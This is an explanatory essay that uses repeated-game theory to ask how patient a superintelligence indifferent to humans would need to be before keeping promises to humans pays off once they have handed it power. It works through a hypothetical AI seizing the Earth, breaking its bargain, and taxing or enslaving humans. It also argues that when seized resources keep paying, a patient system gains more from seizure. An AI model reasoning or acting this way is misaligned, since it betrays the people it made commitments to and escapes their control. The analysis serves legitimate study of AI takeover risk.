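# How patient a superintelligence must be for keeping promises to powerless humans to pay

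## The bargain, the temptation and the role of patience

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at almost every kind of thinking, planning and invention. Nobody has built one. Many writers on AI safety expect that such a system may pursue goals humans do not share, and that people would be unable to stop or correct it. This raises the question of whether humans could strike a bargain with the system while they still have something to offer, and whether it would keep its side once it no longer had to.

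A superintelligence that cares about people, or about promises for their own sake, has reasons to keep the bargain that don't depend on what it gains. The difficult case is a system that gives human welfare no weight and treats promises only as a means to its ends. Such a system keeps its word only when doing so serves its ends better than breaking it. Whether it does depends largely on the system's patience, meaning how it weighs a stream of smaller gains far into the future against one big gain today.

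Suppose a group of governments has an AI system that it can still switch off, but that could grow into a superintelligence if allowed to. The governments agree to allow it, and hand over the data centres, the factories, the power stations and finally the armed forces. In return, the system promises humans the Earth and everything on it, plus a fixed share, say a tenth, of whatever wealth it creates elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a deal of this kind in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also describe a situation in which both sides would badly want to sign because a reckless rival developer is two months away from a different superintelligence that would wipe out both humanity and the first AI.

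The bargain is hard to secure because humans deliver first. They hand over everything at once and cannot take it back, while the superintelligence delivers a little every year, indefinitely. A buyer who pays before the seller ships faces the same problem, but courts can usually enforce the sale. They could not enforce this bargain. As the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), a pact between humans and AIs not to attack each other is too large for any court to enforce, because a successful attack would leave no courts and perhaps nobody to sue.

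*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. If humans cannot read a superintelligence's intentions and no court will enforce its promise, their main remaining reason to believe the promise is that keeping it will continue to serve the system's interests.

After the handover, humans are powerless in the sense that they cannot sanction the superintelligence, whether by fining it, cutting its power or shutting it down. They also cannot retake what they gave it or destroy anything it values, so they cannot even resort to scorched earth, the old practice of burning one's own crops in retreat, which Salib and Goldstein count among the costs that could make an AI hesitate to attack.

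Powerless humans can still refuse to cooperate. They can stop working, or work only enough to feed themselves. They can withhold what they know, and they can disbelieve the next promise, which rules out any arrangement that needs their trust. Refusing takes away nothing the superintelligence already has, but it does deny it future gains. The economist Henry Thompson emphasizes this leverage in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), observing that such a system "cannot steal that which does not yet exist". Whether a superintelligence would want anything that humans could refuse it is contested. If it wants nothing from them, it loses nothing when they refuse, and no amount of patience will make it keep the bargain.

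Suppose that it does want something. Three quantities then describe its position:

- The cooperation flow, c, is what it gains each period from keeping the bargain: the value of human work, information and trust, less whatever it pays humans in return.
- The one-time gain, G, is what it collects in the period in which it breaks the bargain and seizes what humans own.
- The breach payoff, p, is what it gets in every period after that, from people who no longer cooperate and whom it no longer pays.

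The temptation is G − c. A system that breaks its promise loses c − p in every period that follows, and each of these losses is small compared with the temptation.

### Repetition, grim trigger and reputation

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again and can respond to what happened before. A grocer who lets a neighbour buy on credit every week is playing a repeated game.

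Repeated dealings protect people from being cheated only if cheating today changes what happens tomorrow. The simplest severe rule that does this is grim trigger, under which a player cooperates until the other side cheats once, then never cooperates again. A grocer who refuses a neighbour credit for life over one unpaid bill is playing grim trigger. The rule is harsh, but it makes what a cheater loses very easy to calculate.

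*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) gives an example in which a person and an AI player each choose in every round whether to cooperate, for stakes in an experimental currency. If both cooperate, each earns 30. If one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheat earns 37 and the other earns nothing. If neither cooperates, each earns 17. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.8. So c is 30, G is 37 and p is 17 (R, T and P in the paper).

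Against a partner who plays grim trigger, a player who cheats gains 7 extra at once and then earns 13 less in every later round. With a 0.8 chance of continuing after each round, there will be four more rounds on average, so the cheat gives up an expected 52 to gain 7. If the payoffs stay the same but the chance of another round drops to 0.35, the expected loss falls to 7, and at any lower chance cheating is the better choice.

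Grim trigger involves only two parties, but reputation also involves onlookers, who judge what to expect of someone by how that person has treated others. A grocer who hears that a neighbour never paid the butcher, for example, asks him for cash. Yudkowsky and Soares give this as the standard explanation of why humans keep promises, since people who will make many deals want to be known as reliable. For a superintelligence, the onlookers might be other AI systems or human communities it has not yet dealt with. If such onlookers exist and care about a breach, the superintelligence loses the cooperation of everyone who hears about it, as well as that of the victims.

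### What patience is worth

Unlike a future of four more rounds, the bargain over the Earth has no planned end, so adding up its gains requires a rule for how much the distant ones count. The usual rule is a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a benefit one period from now relative to the same benefit now. To someone whose annual δ is 0.9, £100 next year is worth £90 today, and £100 in two years is worth £81. Each further year of delay takes off another tenth of what is left.

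The 0.8 in the experiment reduces the value of future rounds in the same way that impatience would. A round with a 0.8 chance of taking place is worth 0.8 times as much as a certain one, even to a perfectly patient player.

An annual discount rate, r, is another way to measure impatience. Someone with a rate of 5 per cent is indifferent between £100 now and £105 in a year. The discount factor is δ = 1/(1 + r), so an annual rate of 5 per cent corresponds to a factor of about 0.952 and a rate of 0.1 per cent to about 0.999. A patient agent has a low rate and a factor close to 1. To interpret a discount factor, one must know the length of the period, because a factor of 0.952 per year is equivalent to only about 0.61 per decade.

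A benefit of 1 a year for ever, starting a year from now, has a finite value today. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the first year's benefit is worth 0.952 today, the second 0.907 and the third 0.864. The whole series sums to 1/r, where r is the discount rate, which gives 20. This is because a deposit of 20 at 5 per cent interest yields 1 a year for ever if only the interest is withdrawn. Someone who discounts at 5 per cent therefore values 20 today and 1 a year for ever equally. At 0.1 per cent, it takes a deposit of 1,000 to yield the same income, so the same stream is worth 1,000.

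| Payments counted | Value today at 5 per cent | Value today at 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 years | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| First 100 years | 19.8 | 95.1 |
| First 1,000 years | 20.0 | 632 |
| All years | 20 | 1,000 |

Over ten years the two agents hardly differ. By the end of the first century the impatient one has counted nearly everything that will ever matter to it, while the patient one still has more than a third of the total to come after a thousand years. (Some authors also count a payment made today. Thompson does, and writes the value of a steady payoff T as T/(1 − δ), which for a payoff of 1 gives 21 and 1,001.)

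Suppose that breaking the bargain would bring the superintelligence 100 more than keeping it in the year of the breach, and 1 less in every year afterwards. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, those future losses are worth 20 today, so it seizes the Earth. At 0.1 per cent they are worth 1,000, so it keeps its word. The break-even rate is 1 per cent. Two systems with the same goals, strength and indifference to people can therefore act differently if one has a discount rate above 1 per cent and the other below it.

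The existence of a break-even point does not depend on these particular numbers. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) contains a general theorem about two players who repeat their dealings under a contract forever and discount the future by the same factor. If that factor is at or above a patience threshold, δ*, which is below 1, both players can keep the contract with neither having a reason to break it at any stage. The theorem assumes that a return to mutual non-cooperation is a credible threat.

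A lot depends on that assumption when the humans are powerless. Under grim trigger, people who have just lost the Earth must refuse to cooperate ever again, and refusing may well hurt them more than it hurts the superintelligence. If the superintelligence expects them to give in and go back to work, the threat loses most of its deterrent effect.

### Where the main writers stand

Thompson claims that a sufficiently patient superintelligence would restrain itself even if it cared nothing for humans and they could not punish it, because plundering them now would reduce what it could get from them later. In some of his models, though, restraint means a steady tax rather than fair trade, so it is not always the same as keeping a promise.

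Salib and Goldstein claim that the long-run value of many small trades between humans and AIs outweighs what either side could win by attacking, so they want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Their model omits discounting, and they concede that the incentive would fail for an arbitrarily powerful AI, which would lose almost nothing by attacking and would have no need to trade.

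Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no "practical reason to keep its word", since nobody could punish it for breaking a promise and it would gain nothing by spending a large part of the universe on people. A companion page, *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, adds that when a deal is made, humans cannot tell an AI that will keep it from one that will not, so they treat both alike and an AI gains nothing by being trustworthy.

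Much of this disagreement is about whether humans would have anything left to offer, that is, whether c would exceed p. If it would, the outcome depends on how patient a superintelligence must be to gain more by keeping the bargain than by breaking it, and on how patient it would actually be.

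## The discount factor at which keeping a promise pays

Consider a superintelligence that has kept the bargain so far and is deciding, at the start of a period, whether to go on. Humans play grim trigger, so one breach ends their cooperation for good. If the system keeps its word from now on, it receives c in this period and in every later one. The next payment is worth δc today, the one after that δ²c, and the whole series adds up to

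c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ).

If the system breaks its word, it receives G at once and p in every period afterwards. The later payments begin one period from now, so together they are worth δp/(1 − δ), and breaking is worth

G + δp/(1 − δ).

Keeping the bargain pays when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns this condition into c ≥ (1 − δ)G + δp. Moving the terms in δ to one side gives δ(G − p) ≥ G − c, and dividing by G − p gives the patience threshold:

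δ ≥ δ* = (G − c)/(G − p).

The top of the fraction is the temptation, and the bottom is the temptation plus c − p, the loss in each period after a breach. For the experiment with payoffs of 30, 37 and 17, the formula gives 7/20, or 0.35, which matches the break-even chance of another round worked out earlier. (All this supposes that p is below c. If it isn't, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.)

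A system below the threshold gains nothing by waiting before it seizes. Each period of delay brings in c but postpones everything a breach would bring, and the system loses more than c from the postponement. Above the threshold, waiting another period is always worth it, so the system is never better off breaking its promise as long as c, G and p stay the same.

G is the system's net gain from a seizure, so it depends on how well humans can defend themselves. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys a fifth of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning, so each side's expected share is 40 per cent of the original total. Suppose that human cooperation is worth 1 per cent of all resources a year, and that the system gains nothing further after a breach. With G at 40 per cent, the system keeps the bargain at any discount rate up to about 2.6 per cent a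 year. The system must be more patient once humans have given up their weapons, because a seizure then involves no destruction and no risk of defeat. G rises to 100 per cent, and the highest discount rate at which the system keeps the bargain falls to about 1 per cent.

The formula also depends on how long humans refuse to cooperate. For a perfectly patient system with p at zero and a flow worth 1 per cent of G a year, the refusal must last 99 years to outweigh the temptation. A refusal that ends after a decade doesn't deter such a system unless humans make it return what it took before they resume work.

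### The threshold as an interest rate

When p is zero, the threshold simplifies to δ* = 1 − c/G. The equivalent condition on the annual discount rate is r ≤ c/(G − c). Since c is usually small compared with G, the bargain holds if r is at most about c/G, the annual cooperation flow divided by the one-time gain.

A landlord uses the same rule to decide whether to sell. A flat that would sell for £100,000 and brings in £1,000 a year in rent is worth keeping only for a landlord patient enough to discount the future at about 1 per cent a year or less.

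| Annual cooperation flow, as a share of G | Patience threshold δ* (per year) | Highest annual discount rate at which the bargain holds | Delay that halves a benefit's value at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.9 | 11.1 per cent | 6.6 years |
| 1 per cent | 0.99 | 1.01 per cent | 69 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.999 | 0.1 per cent | 693 years |
| 0.0001 per cent | 0.999999 | 0.0001 per cent | 693,000 years |

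The required patience is inversely proportional to the human contribution. A system that gets a tenth of G from humans every year can be fairly impatient and still keep its promises. One that gets a millionth of G must value a benefit 693,000 years away at least half as much as the same benefit today.

If the system can still extract p after a breach, the highest discount rate at which keeping the promise pays is (c − p)/(G − c). If forced labour yielded half as much as willing cooperation did, every rate in the table would roughly halve.

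### Why more frequent dealings do not help

The two sides wouldn't make the bargain safer by dealing every day instead of every year. A system that discounts at 5 per cent a year has an annual factor of 0.952, well short of the 0.99 it needs when the annual flow is 1 per cent of G. Its daily factor is higher, at 0.99987, but splitting the same flow over 365 days raises the factor it needs to about 0.99997.

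But the threshold rises as well. A day's cooperation is worth only a 365th of a year's, while the superintelligence can still seize everything at once, so the daily flow is 1/36,500 of G and the daily threshold is about 0.99997. The system still falls short of this threshold, which compounds over 365 days to 0.990, the same as the annual one. In general, shortening the period reduces the loss from waiting and the reward for waiting by the same fraction, so it doesn't change whether the superintelligence gains by keeping its promise.

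Shorter periods do help when they reduce what a cheat can take. If a grocer bills a neighbour every week instead of every month, the neighbour can leave without paying for only a week's groceries. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on this effect. They want humans and AIs to trade in small lots, such as one unit of computing power for one vaccine, so that neither side gains much by cheating on a single contract and a court can deal with it if one does. But an attacker takes everything, not just what is at stake in the latest contract, so making the trades smaller doesn't reduce the gain from attacking.

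### Salib and Goldstein's model with discounting added

Salib and Goldstein compare many small trades with one big attack. In each round, a human and an AI can exchange goods under an enforceable contract. An honest exchange gives each a payoff of 3, and cheating gives the cheater only 2, because a court makes it pay damages. Either side can attack instead. An attacker gets 5,000 if the other side is trading and 1,000 if both attack, and any attack ends the game.

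Each exchange earns a player only 3, far less than 5,000, but the players can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade then beats every other strategy. They acknowledge in a footnote that the model ignores discounting, and add that including it would, in general, "simply mean more iterations were required for cooperation to dominate".

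That is true only above a certain level of patience. With discounting, the first n exchanges are worth 3(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) today, where δ is now the discount factor per exchange. As n grows, this total approaches 3/(1 − δ) from below, so if 3/(1 − δ) is less than 5,000, the total never reaches 5,000. The break-even factor is the familiar threshold with c = 3, G = 5,000 and p = 0, which is 4,997/5,000, or 0.9994.

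| Discount factor per exchange | Value today of trading for ever | Exchanges needed to pass 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | Unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | About 1,820 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | About 3,580 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | Never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Never |
| 0.99 | 300 | Never |

At a discount factor of 0.9999, the footnote is right, and discounting adds about 150 exchanges to the number needed. At 0.9995, discounting more than doubles the number of exchanges needed. Below 0.9994, no number of exchanges is enough. A player with a factor of 0.999 values an endless future of honest trade at 3,000 and would attack in the first round.

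The appendix to Salib and Goldstein's article also leaves out discounting. It uses smaller payoffs, 10 for ending the game and 4 for each round of cooperation, so three rounds are enough to make peace the better choice. They comment that slight changes to the payoffs would only change how many rounds it takes. With discounting, three rounds are enough only if the discount factor is at least about 0.82, and below 0.6 even endless cooperation is worth less than 10.

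Another assumption makes peace look more stable than it would be. In their model an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 whenever it attacks, so an AI that attacks after 1,000 exchanges forfeits the 3,000 it has already earned. This means that 1,667 completed exchanges would make an attack unprofitable for good. A real system would presumably keep the computing power it had bought. In that case its past trades have no bearing on the choice, and at every exchange it compares 5,000 with the trades still to come. Those must be worth 5,000 today, however many have gone before. (Salib and Goldstein do specify that the number of exchanges must have no fixed limit.)

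A factor of 0.9994 is more demanding the less often the two sides make an exchange. If they make one a day, it corresponds to a discount rate of about 22 per cent a year with continuous compounding, or a little over 24 per cent by the annual convention used so far. Very few agents described as patient would have a higher rate than that. If they make one exchange a year, it corresponds to a rate of 0.06 per cent.

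This is consistent with the point about shorter periods, because the highest tolerable rate changes with the annual flow. Daily exchanges worth 3 each bring in 1,095 a year, which is 22 per cent of 5,000, while a single yearly exchange brings in 0.06 per cent. Salib and Goldstein expect contract rights to make many billions of agreements possible, and the combined flow from these could be large. Their numbers are schematic, as they say, so they can't be used to determine how large that flow would be relative to G.

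With one exchange a year, even a superintelligence that discounts at 0.1 per cent a year would attack, so a "patient" one has to be more patient than the word usually implies. Thompson argues that the very worst outcome requires, among other things, a myopic superintelligence, but few people would call a system with that discount rate myopic.

### The chance that the relationship ends anyway

A superintelligence might care about the future as much as the present and still expect not to have one. A rival system might replace it, or some disaster might wipe out the humans it trades with. Let h, the hazard, be the chance in each period that something outside the bargain ends the relationship. The next period's benefit then arrives with probability 1 − h and is worth δ when it does, so the effective discount factor is

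δ(1 − h).

The bargain holds when δ multiplied by the system's estimated chance of surviving each year is at least δ*. A perfectly patient system, with δ equal to 1, that expects a 5 per cent chance of replacement each year therefore behaves exactly like a system with a discount factor of 0.95 that expects never to be replaced.

For small values, the discount rate and the hazard add. When p is zero, keeping the promise is worthwhile only if their sum is no more than about c/G. If the annual flow is 1 per cent of G, a system that discounts at 0.4 per cent can tolerate a hazard of about 0.6 per cent a year. If the hazard alone is above 1 per cent, even a system that doesn't discount the future gains more by breaking the promise.

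In Salib and Goldstein's game, a perfectly patient player prefers trade only if the hazard is at most 0.0006 per exchange. The expected number of exchanges at that hazard is 1/0.0006, or about 1,667, the same figure as in their undiscounted calculation. A perfectly patient system must therefore expect at least that many exchanges on average, counting from today, though it doesn't need to be sure of them. If exchanges are daily, it could accept a chance of about 20 per cent a year that the relationship would end. If they are yearly, the relationship must last at least 1,667 years on average.

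The adjustment assumes that the hazard is the same whether or not the system keeps its word. The formula therefore omits a further reason to break the bargain, which a system would have if it could make itself safer by seizing human resources, for instance by using them to defeat a rival.

### What meeting the threshold guarantees

The general result behind this threshold is the folk theorem, which game theorists knew long before anyone applied it to AI. They call it that because it circulated among them before anyone published a proof.

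*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gives an early version of the theorem with discounting. A supergame is a game repeated without end, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Friedman showed that players can sustain an outcome better for all of them than a Nash equilibrium of the single game, if they are patient enough and threaten to return to that equilibrium forever after a breach. The threshold formula applies this argument to one bargain. When Fudenberg and Maskin extended the theorem in the 1980s, they described Friedman's work as an early exception in a field that mostly studied endless games without discounting.

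The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but mutual distrust is usually one too. Salib and Goldstein accept that this is true of their own model, which they call a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each leaves to chase a hare if he expects the others to do so. Similarly, the AI wants to trade if it expects humans to trade, and to attack if it expects them to attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade is still the natural choice because its payoff is so much higher, but they concede that the case weakens when the two payoffs are closer together or when the players doubt each other.

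Humans who have handed over their weapons cannot attack, so that fear disappears. But a milder version of the problem remains, because people who expect the superintelligence to seize everything have little reason to work hard or invest for its benefit. If they hold back, c falls, and seizure becomes the better choice for a system that would otherwise have kept its promise.

### When neither side knows how patient the other is

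So far we have assumed that both sides know δ. In practice, humans would have to guess how patient the superintelligence was, and it would have to guess what they believed. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, work out how much trust cooperation requires in that case.

In their game, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. So c = 3, G = 4, p = 1 and δ* = 1/3. (They write λ for the discount factor.) In a variant, players can also cheat in a way that yields a larger amount, a. The threshold then becomes (a − 3)/(a − 1), which is again (G − c)/(G − p), now with G = a, and it approaches 1 as a grows.

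Each player knows its own discount factor but not the other's, and either plays grim trigger or never cooperates at all. Let q be the probability that the other player is going to cooperate. A player who cooperates loses 1 in the first round if the other turns out to be a defector. If the other does cooperate, the player gains (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ) compared with cheating at once. Weighing the two, cooperation pays when

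q ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

Cooperating is worthwhile for a player with a discount factor of exactly 1/3 only if that player is certain the other will cooperate. At 1/2, a 50% chance is enough, and at 3/4, a one-in-six chance is enough. More patient players can accept more risk because one bad round matters little to them compared with a long run of good ones.

Maor and Solan then show that a little doubt about the other player's discount factor can raise the threshold considerably. Suppose each player knows the other's discount factor to within a small margin, and thinks it equally likely to be above or below its own. A player at exactly 1/3 cooperates only if it is certain that the other will too, but it sees an even chance that the other is below 1/3 and will defect, so it defects. A player slightly above 1/3 knows this and sees too high a chance that the other will defect, so it defects too. The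 same reasoning applies at each slightly higher discount factor up to 1/2, where an even chance of cooperation is enough. The threshold therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 for any margin above zero, however small.

The same reasoning applies to Salib and Goldstein's game, in which humans can attack too. A player who thinks the other side is as likely to attack as not expects 3,000 from attacking first, and half the value of endless trade from trading. Trade is therefore worth the risk only if its full value is at least 6,000, which requires a discount factor of 0.9995 instead of 0.9994. With one exchange a year, the highest yearly discount rate at which trade pays falls from 0.06 to 0.05 per cent, a modest change that is much smaller than the effect of plausible changes in c or G.

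Cooperation unravels more because of what the players believe about each other's beliefs than because of the size of their errors. Maor and Solan also consider a case in which the discount factors are very nearly common knowledge, so that each player is almost sure of them, almost sure that the other is almost sure, and so on. Cooperation then survives in almost every case where it would with full information, at least if players are willing to pass up a very small gain. A public and credible measurement of a system's patience could therefore support the bargain better than a precise private estimate.

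A patient player can also try to prove its patience. In another of their examples, one player has a factor of 1/2, and the second has either 1/2 or 1/4, with 1/4 the likelier. The first is too suspicious to cooperate at the start. But a patient second player can cooperate alone in the first round, accept a payoff of zero, and win the other's trust from then on. This is worth 3 to it, against 2 for never cooperating. An impatient player who tried the same trick in order to cheat in the second round would get at most 1.08, against 1.33 for never cooperating, so it doesn't bother. (The paper gives the last figure as 2, having used the patient player's factor, but the comparison comes out the same way.)

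Proving patience this way takes a very large sacrifice when there is a lot to seize. Suppose, using Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, that humans will trade only with a system that has first made a sacrifice. A system with a discount factor of 0.999 would give up as much as 4,995 for the chance to seize 5,000 one exchange later, so the sacrifice must be larger than that to rule it out. A system with a factor of 0.9999 would willingly make such a sacrifice, since the trade that follows is worth nearly 30,000 to it. But the sacrifice needed to tell the two apart is about as large as everything humans are about to put within the system's reach, and a system that doesn't yet own anything on that scale cannot make it.

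### Reputation with short-lived partners

A record of kept promises is another way to win trust, and here patience helps a great deal. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) study a long-lived player who faces a series of partners, each of whom plays only once but can see everything that happened before. The partners think it possible, though perhaps very unlikely, that the long-lived player always follows one fixed strategy, the one it would most like to commit to. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the long-lived player then earns at least a certain amount in any Nash equilibrium. As the player's discount factor approaches 1, this minimum approaches what it would earn if everyone took the commitment for granted.

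The proof in Manea's *Reputation* (2016) counts the periods in which partners think the committed action unlikely. Suppose people give a superintelligence one chance in a thousand of being the kind that always keeps its promises. Each time it keeps a promise they had given it at most an even chance of keeping, their probability that it is that kind at least doubles. A probability cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most nine such periods, or nineteen if people start at one in a million.

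Nine bad years matter much less to a patient system than to an impatient one. A system that earns nothing in those years and the full flow afterwards keeps about 64 per cent of the value of being trusted from the start if it discounts at 5 per cent a year, and about 99 per cent if it discounts at 0.1 per cent. A patient system that cares nothing for promises can therefore get nearly all the benefits of being trusted by imitating one that does care.

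The theorem only partly fits the bargain over the Earth. The system might most like to commit to leaving humans just enough to keep them cooperating, which would be closer to the steady tax in some of Thompson's models than to an even trade. Fudenberg and Levine also note that their result needs modifying when the two sides don't move simultaneously, because different strategies can then look the same to the partners. This is a serious problem when humans deliver first. If they never hand anything over, a system that would have kept its promise behaves the same as one that would have broken it, and neither can build a record.

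The guarantee is also weaker when the partners are long-lived, as governments are. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives the corresponding minimum for a patient player whose partner also cares about the future, and shows that it is generally lower than Fudenberg and Levine's. Unlike a partner who plays only once, a long-lived partner may not simply respond to what it expects today, because it may be holding out for something better later.

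High earnings do not imply good conduct in every period, either. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, Li and Pei (2020) separately examine how often a patient player actually takes the committed action. Their applications include capital taxation, where a government may profit from investors' trust and then be tempted to abuse it.

Above all, the theorem assumes that partners keep coming whatever the player does, but a superintelligence that seizes the Earth may leave no later partners worth impressing. Reputation can increase c by attracting people who would otherwise have stayed away, and it can reduce p by driving them off after a breach. It does not reduce G, so a system must still be patient enough that the flow it gets from being trusted outweighs everything it could take at once.

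## When more patience does not protect humans

According to the threshold formula, a more patient superintelligence has reason to keep a wider range of bargains. Thompson gives the most complete argument that this is reassuring. But the restraint that patience produces in his models may fall far short of keeping a promise, and under other conditions patience makes seizure more attractive.

Thompson's superintelligence needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If governments can punish theft and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the system buys the zinc. Thompson then works out how the system would behave without that protection.

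### Rivals, a monopolist and a single encounter

Suppose several superintelligences each control a territory and none can raid another's. Each can steal all the zinc its people have, or it can skim, which means taking a smaller amount without paying. Humans play grim trigger, so after a theft they permanently move part of their production to a rival that takes less. They put up with skimming because it leaves them better off than moving would. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which superintelligences attract people by taking less from them.

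If the rivals collude, or one is far stronger than the rest, people face a monopolist and have nowhere else to go. The monopolist can also steal everything, but people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. So it can instead tax them and leave them enough to make further work worthwhile. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. A ruler who can tax an entire economy for years has an "encompassing interest" in keeping it productive.

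Both cases depend on the same comparison. The table matches Thompson's payoffs to the symbols used so far and adds an example in which people mine 100 tonnes of zinc a year.

| Thompson's payoff | What the superintelligence does | Symbol used here | Example (value in tonnes of zinc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Steals everything in the first year | G | 100 |
| T | Skims or taxes every year | c | 60 |
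| s | Gets what it can in each year after a theft | p | 20 |
| E | Trades at the market price | None | 10 |

Skimming or taxing is at least as good as stealing when

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s),

which is the patience threshold in Thompson's notation. In the example it equals 40/80, or 0.5. Stealing brings in an extra 40 tonnes at once and loses 40 tonnes in every later year, so even a system with a discount rate of 100 per cent a year would hold back.

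The threshold is this low because a theft yields only one year's output. If it also yielded mines, machinery and reserves worth 1,000 tonnes, S would be 1,100. The threshold would rise to 0.963, and the highest discount rate at which keeping promises pays would fall to 3.8 per cent a year. Whether the conditions for restraint are "surprisingly weak", as Thompson describes them, depends on how much there is to take at once.

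Being able to leave helps protect people because it lowers s. If everyone left after a theft and s fell to zero, the threshold in the original example would drop from 0.5 to 0.4. People can take their skills with them but not their farmland or mines, so the threat of leaving is weaker when the system's goal is to get the land.

Thompson's last case looks hopeless at first. The superintelligence deals with a group of people only once, so it has no later income from them to protect, and it will steal any surplus it finds. But the people move first, and they can choose to produce only what they need to live on. The system can then either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they have not yet mined. There is no cooperation flow here, only a single purchase. Paying in advance is worthwhile when

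β ≥ I/E,

where β is the discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery, E is the value of the purchase and I is what the system would earn by ignoring these people and doing something else. If E is 10 and I is 6, β must be at least 0.6. If I is 9.9, it must be at least 0.99, and if I is more than 10, no β is high enough. Thompson concludes that the system need only be "somewhat patient". However, a system with other good ways to get zinc would have to be very patient.

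If humans buy on credit, the superintelligence delivers first and humans second, the reverse of the bargain over the Earth. Humans then don't need to trust it to deliver goods that don't exist yet, but they still need to trust it not to take land that already exists. Thompson assumes that people living at subsistence have too little to be worth stealing from, which may be true of their zinc but not of their land.

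He concludes from these cases that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: humans cannot impose sanctions, they cannot leave, and the superintelligence is myopic. He therefore warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by giving them short-term goals. Such an AI might seek less power, but if it became powerful anyway, it would have little reason to leave people anything.

### A ruler that never pays

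In both of Thompson's repeated cases, the superintelligence never trades. In the example, taxing brings in 60 tonnes a year, while buying zinc at the market price is worth only 10 after payment. More patience does not change this, because it increases the value of both streams in the same proportion. Thompson ranks the payoff from honest trade (E) below the payoff from theft (s), so a system that had to choose between the two would steal at any discount factor.

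A superintelligence that had promised humans the Earth and a tenth of its other wealth would therefore break that promise and tax them instead. It would be patient enough to avoid ruining them, but they would have no say over how much it took.

Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education where these increased the total it could extract, and would avoid torture that reduced output. This gives people some protection from pointless cruelty, but the owner has no reason to support someone whose upkeep will always cost more than their work is worth.

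The monopolist can end up with something closer to a bargain if it limits its own powers, as rulers have sometimes done so that their subjects would invest more. Thompson suggests that a superintelligence might commit to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share. Suppose a cap of 40 per cent encourages people to mine 160 tonnes a year instead of 100. The superintelligence then collects 64 tonnes instead of 60, and people keep 96 instead of 40.

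But nobody can enforce the cap, so the system must be patient enough to respect it. If it breaks the cap, it can seize 160 tonnes in the first year. With p still at 20, the patience threshold is 96/140, or about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the heavier tax. The more generous arrangement is better for both sides, but keeping it takes more patience because it leaves more for the system to seize.

### When what it seizes keeps paying

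Thompson's results assume that a seizure lowers the superintelligence's later income. This makes sense for zinc that people have to mine. But land, sunlight and ore can keep producing income after their owners are gone, and a superintelligence might use them better than humans did.

Suppose that seized land, energy and matter bring the system an income of a in every period, starting with the period of the breach, and that it gets nothing further from humans. Then p equals a. The immediate gain, over and above the first period's income, is G − a, which might consist of stocks of fuel and finished goods. Keeping the bargain is worth c/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth

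(G − a) + a/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that keeping the bargain pays only if

c − a ≥ (1 − δ)(G − a).

The left side is the income the system gives up each period by breaking its promise. The right side is the immediate gain from breaking it, expressed as an equivalent income per period. This gets smaller as the system gets more patient. If a is at least as large as c, the left side is zero or negative while the right side is positive, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough to make keeping the promise pay.

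The next table takes an immediate gain of 1,000 and a cooperation flow of 10 a year.

| Yearly income from seized resources (a) | Patience threshold δ* | Highest annual discount rate at which the bargain holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.01 per cent |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.50 per cent |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.10 per cent |
| 9.9 | 0.9999 | 0.01 per cent |
| 10 or more | None below 1 | None |

Once a is larger than c, a more patient system has a stronger reason to break the bargain and seize the Earth, because it puts more value on owning it in the distant future. If a is 11, then for a system that discounts at 5 per cent a year, breaking the bargain is worth 1,021 more than keeping it. For one that discounts at 0.1 per cent, the difference is 2,001.

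A short online post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, gives an example in which a is far larger than c. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, both gain, and the AI gets its video for 10 joules instead of 20. But if the AI seized the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos. The trade saves the AI 10 joules and the seizure gains it 10,000, so a is a thousand times c.

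The post also argues that an AI with a longer future would attempt a seizure at worse odds. This holds if a failed attempt carries a fixed penalty as well as the loss of all later trade, because the penalty matters less as the future gets longer. With the post's energy figures, the chance of success the AI needs falls towards one in a thousand as its future gets longer.

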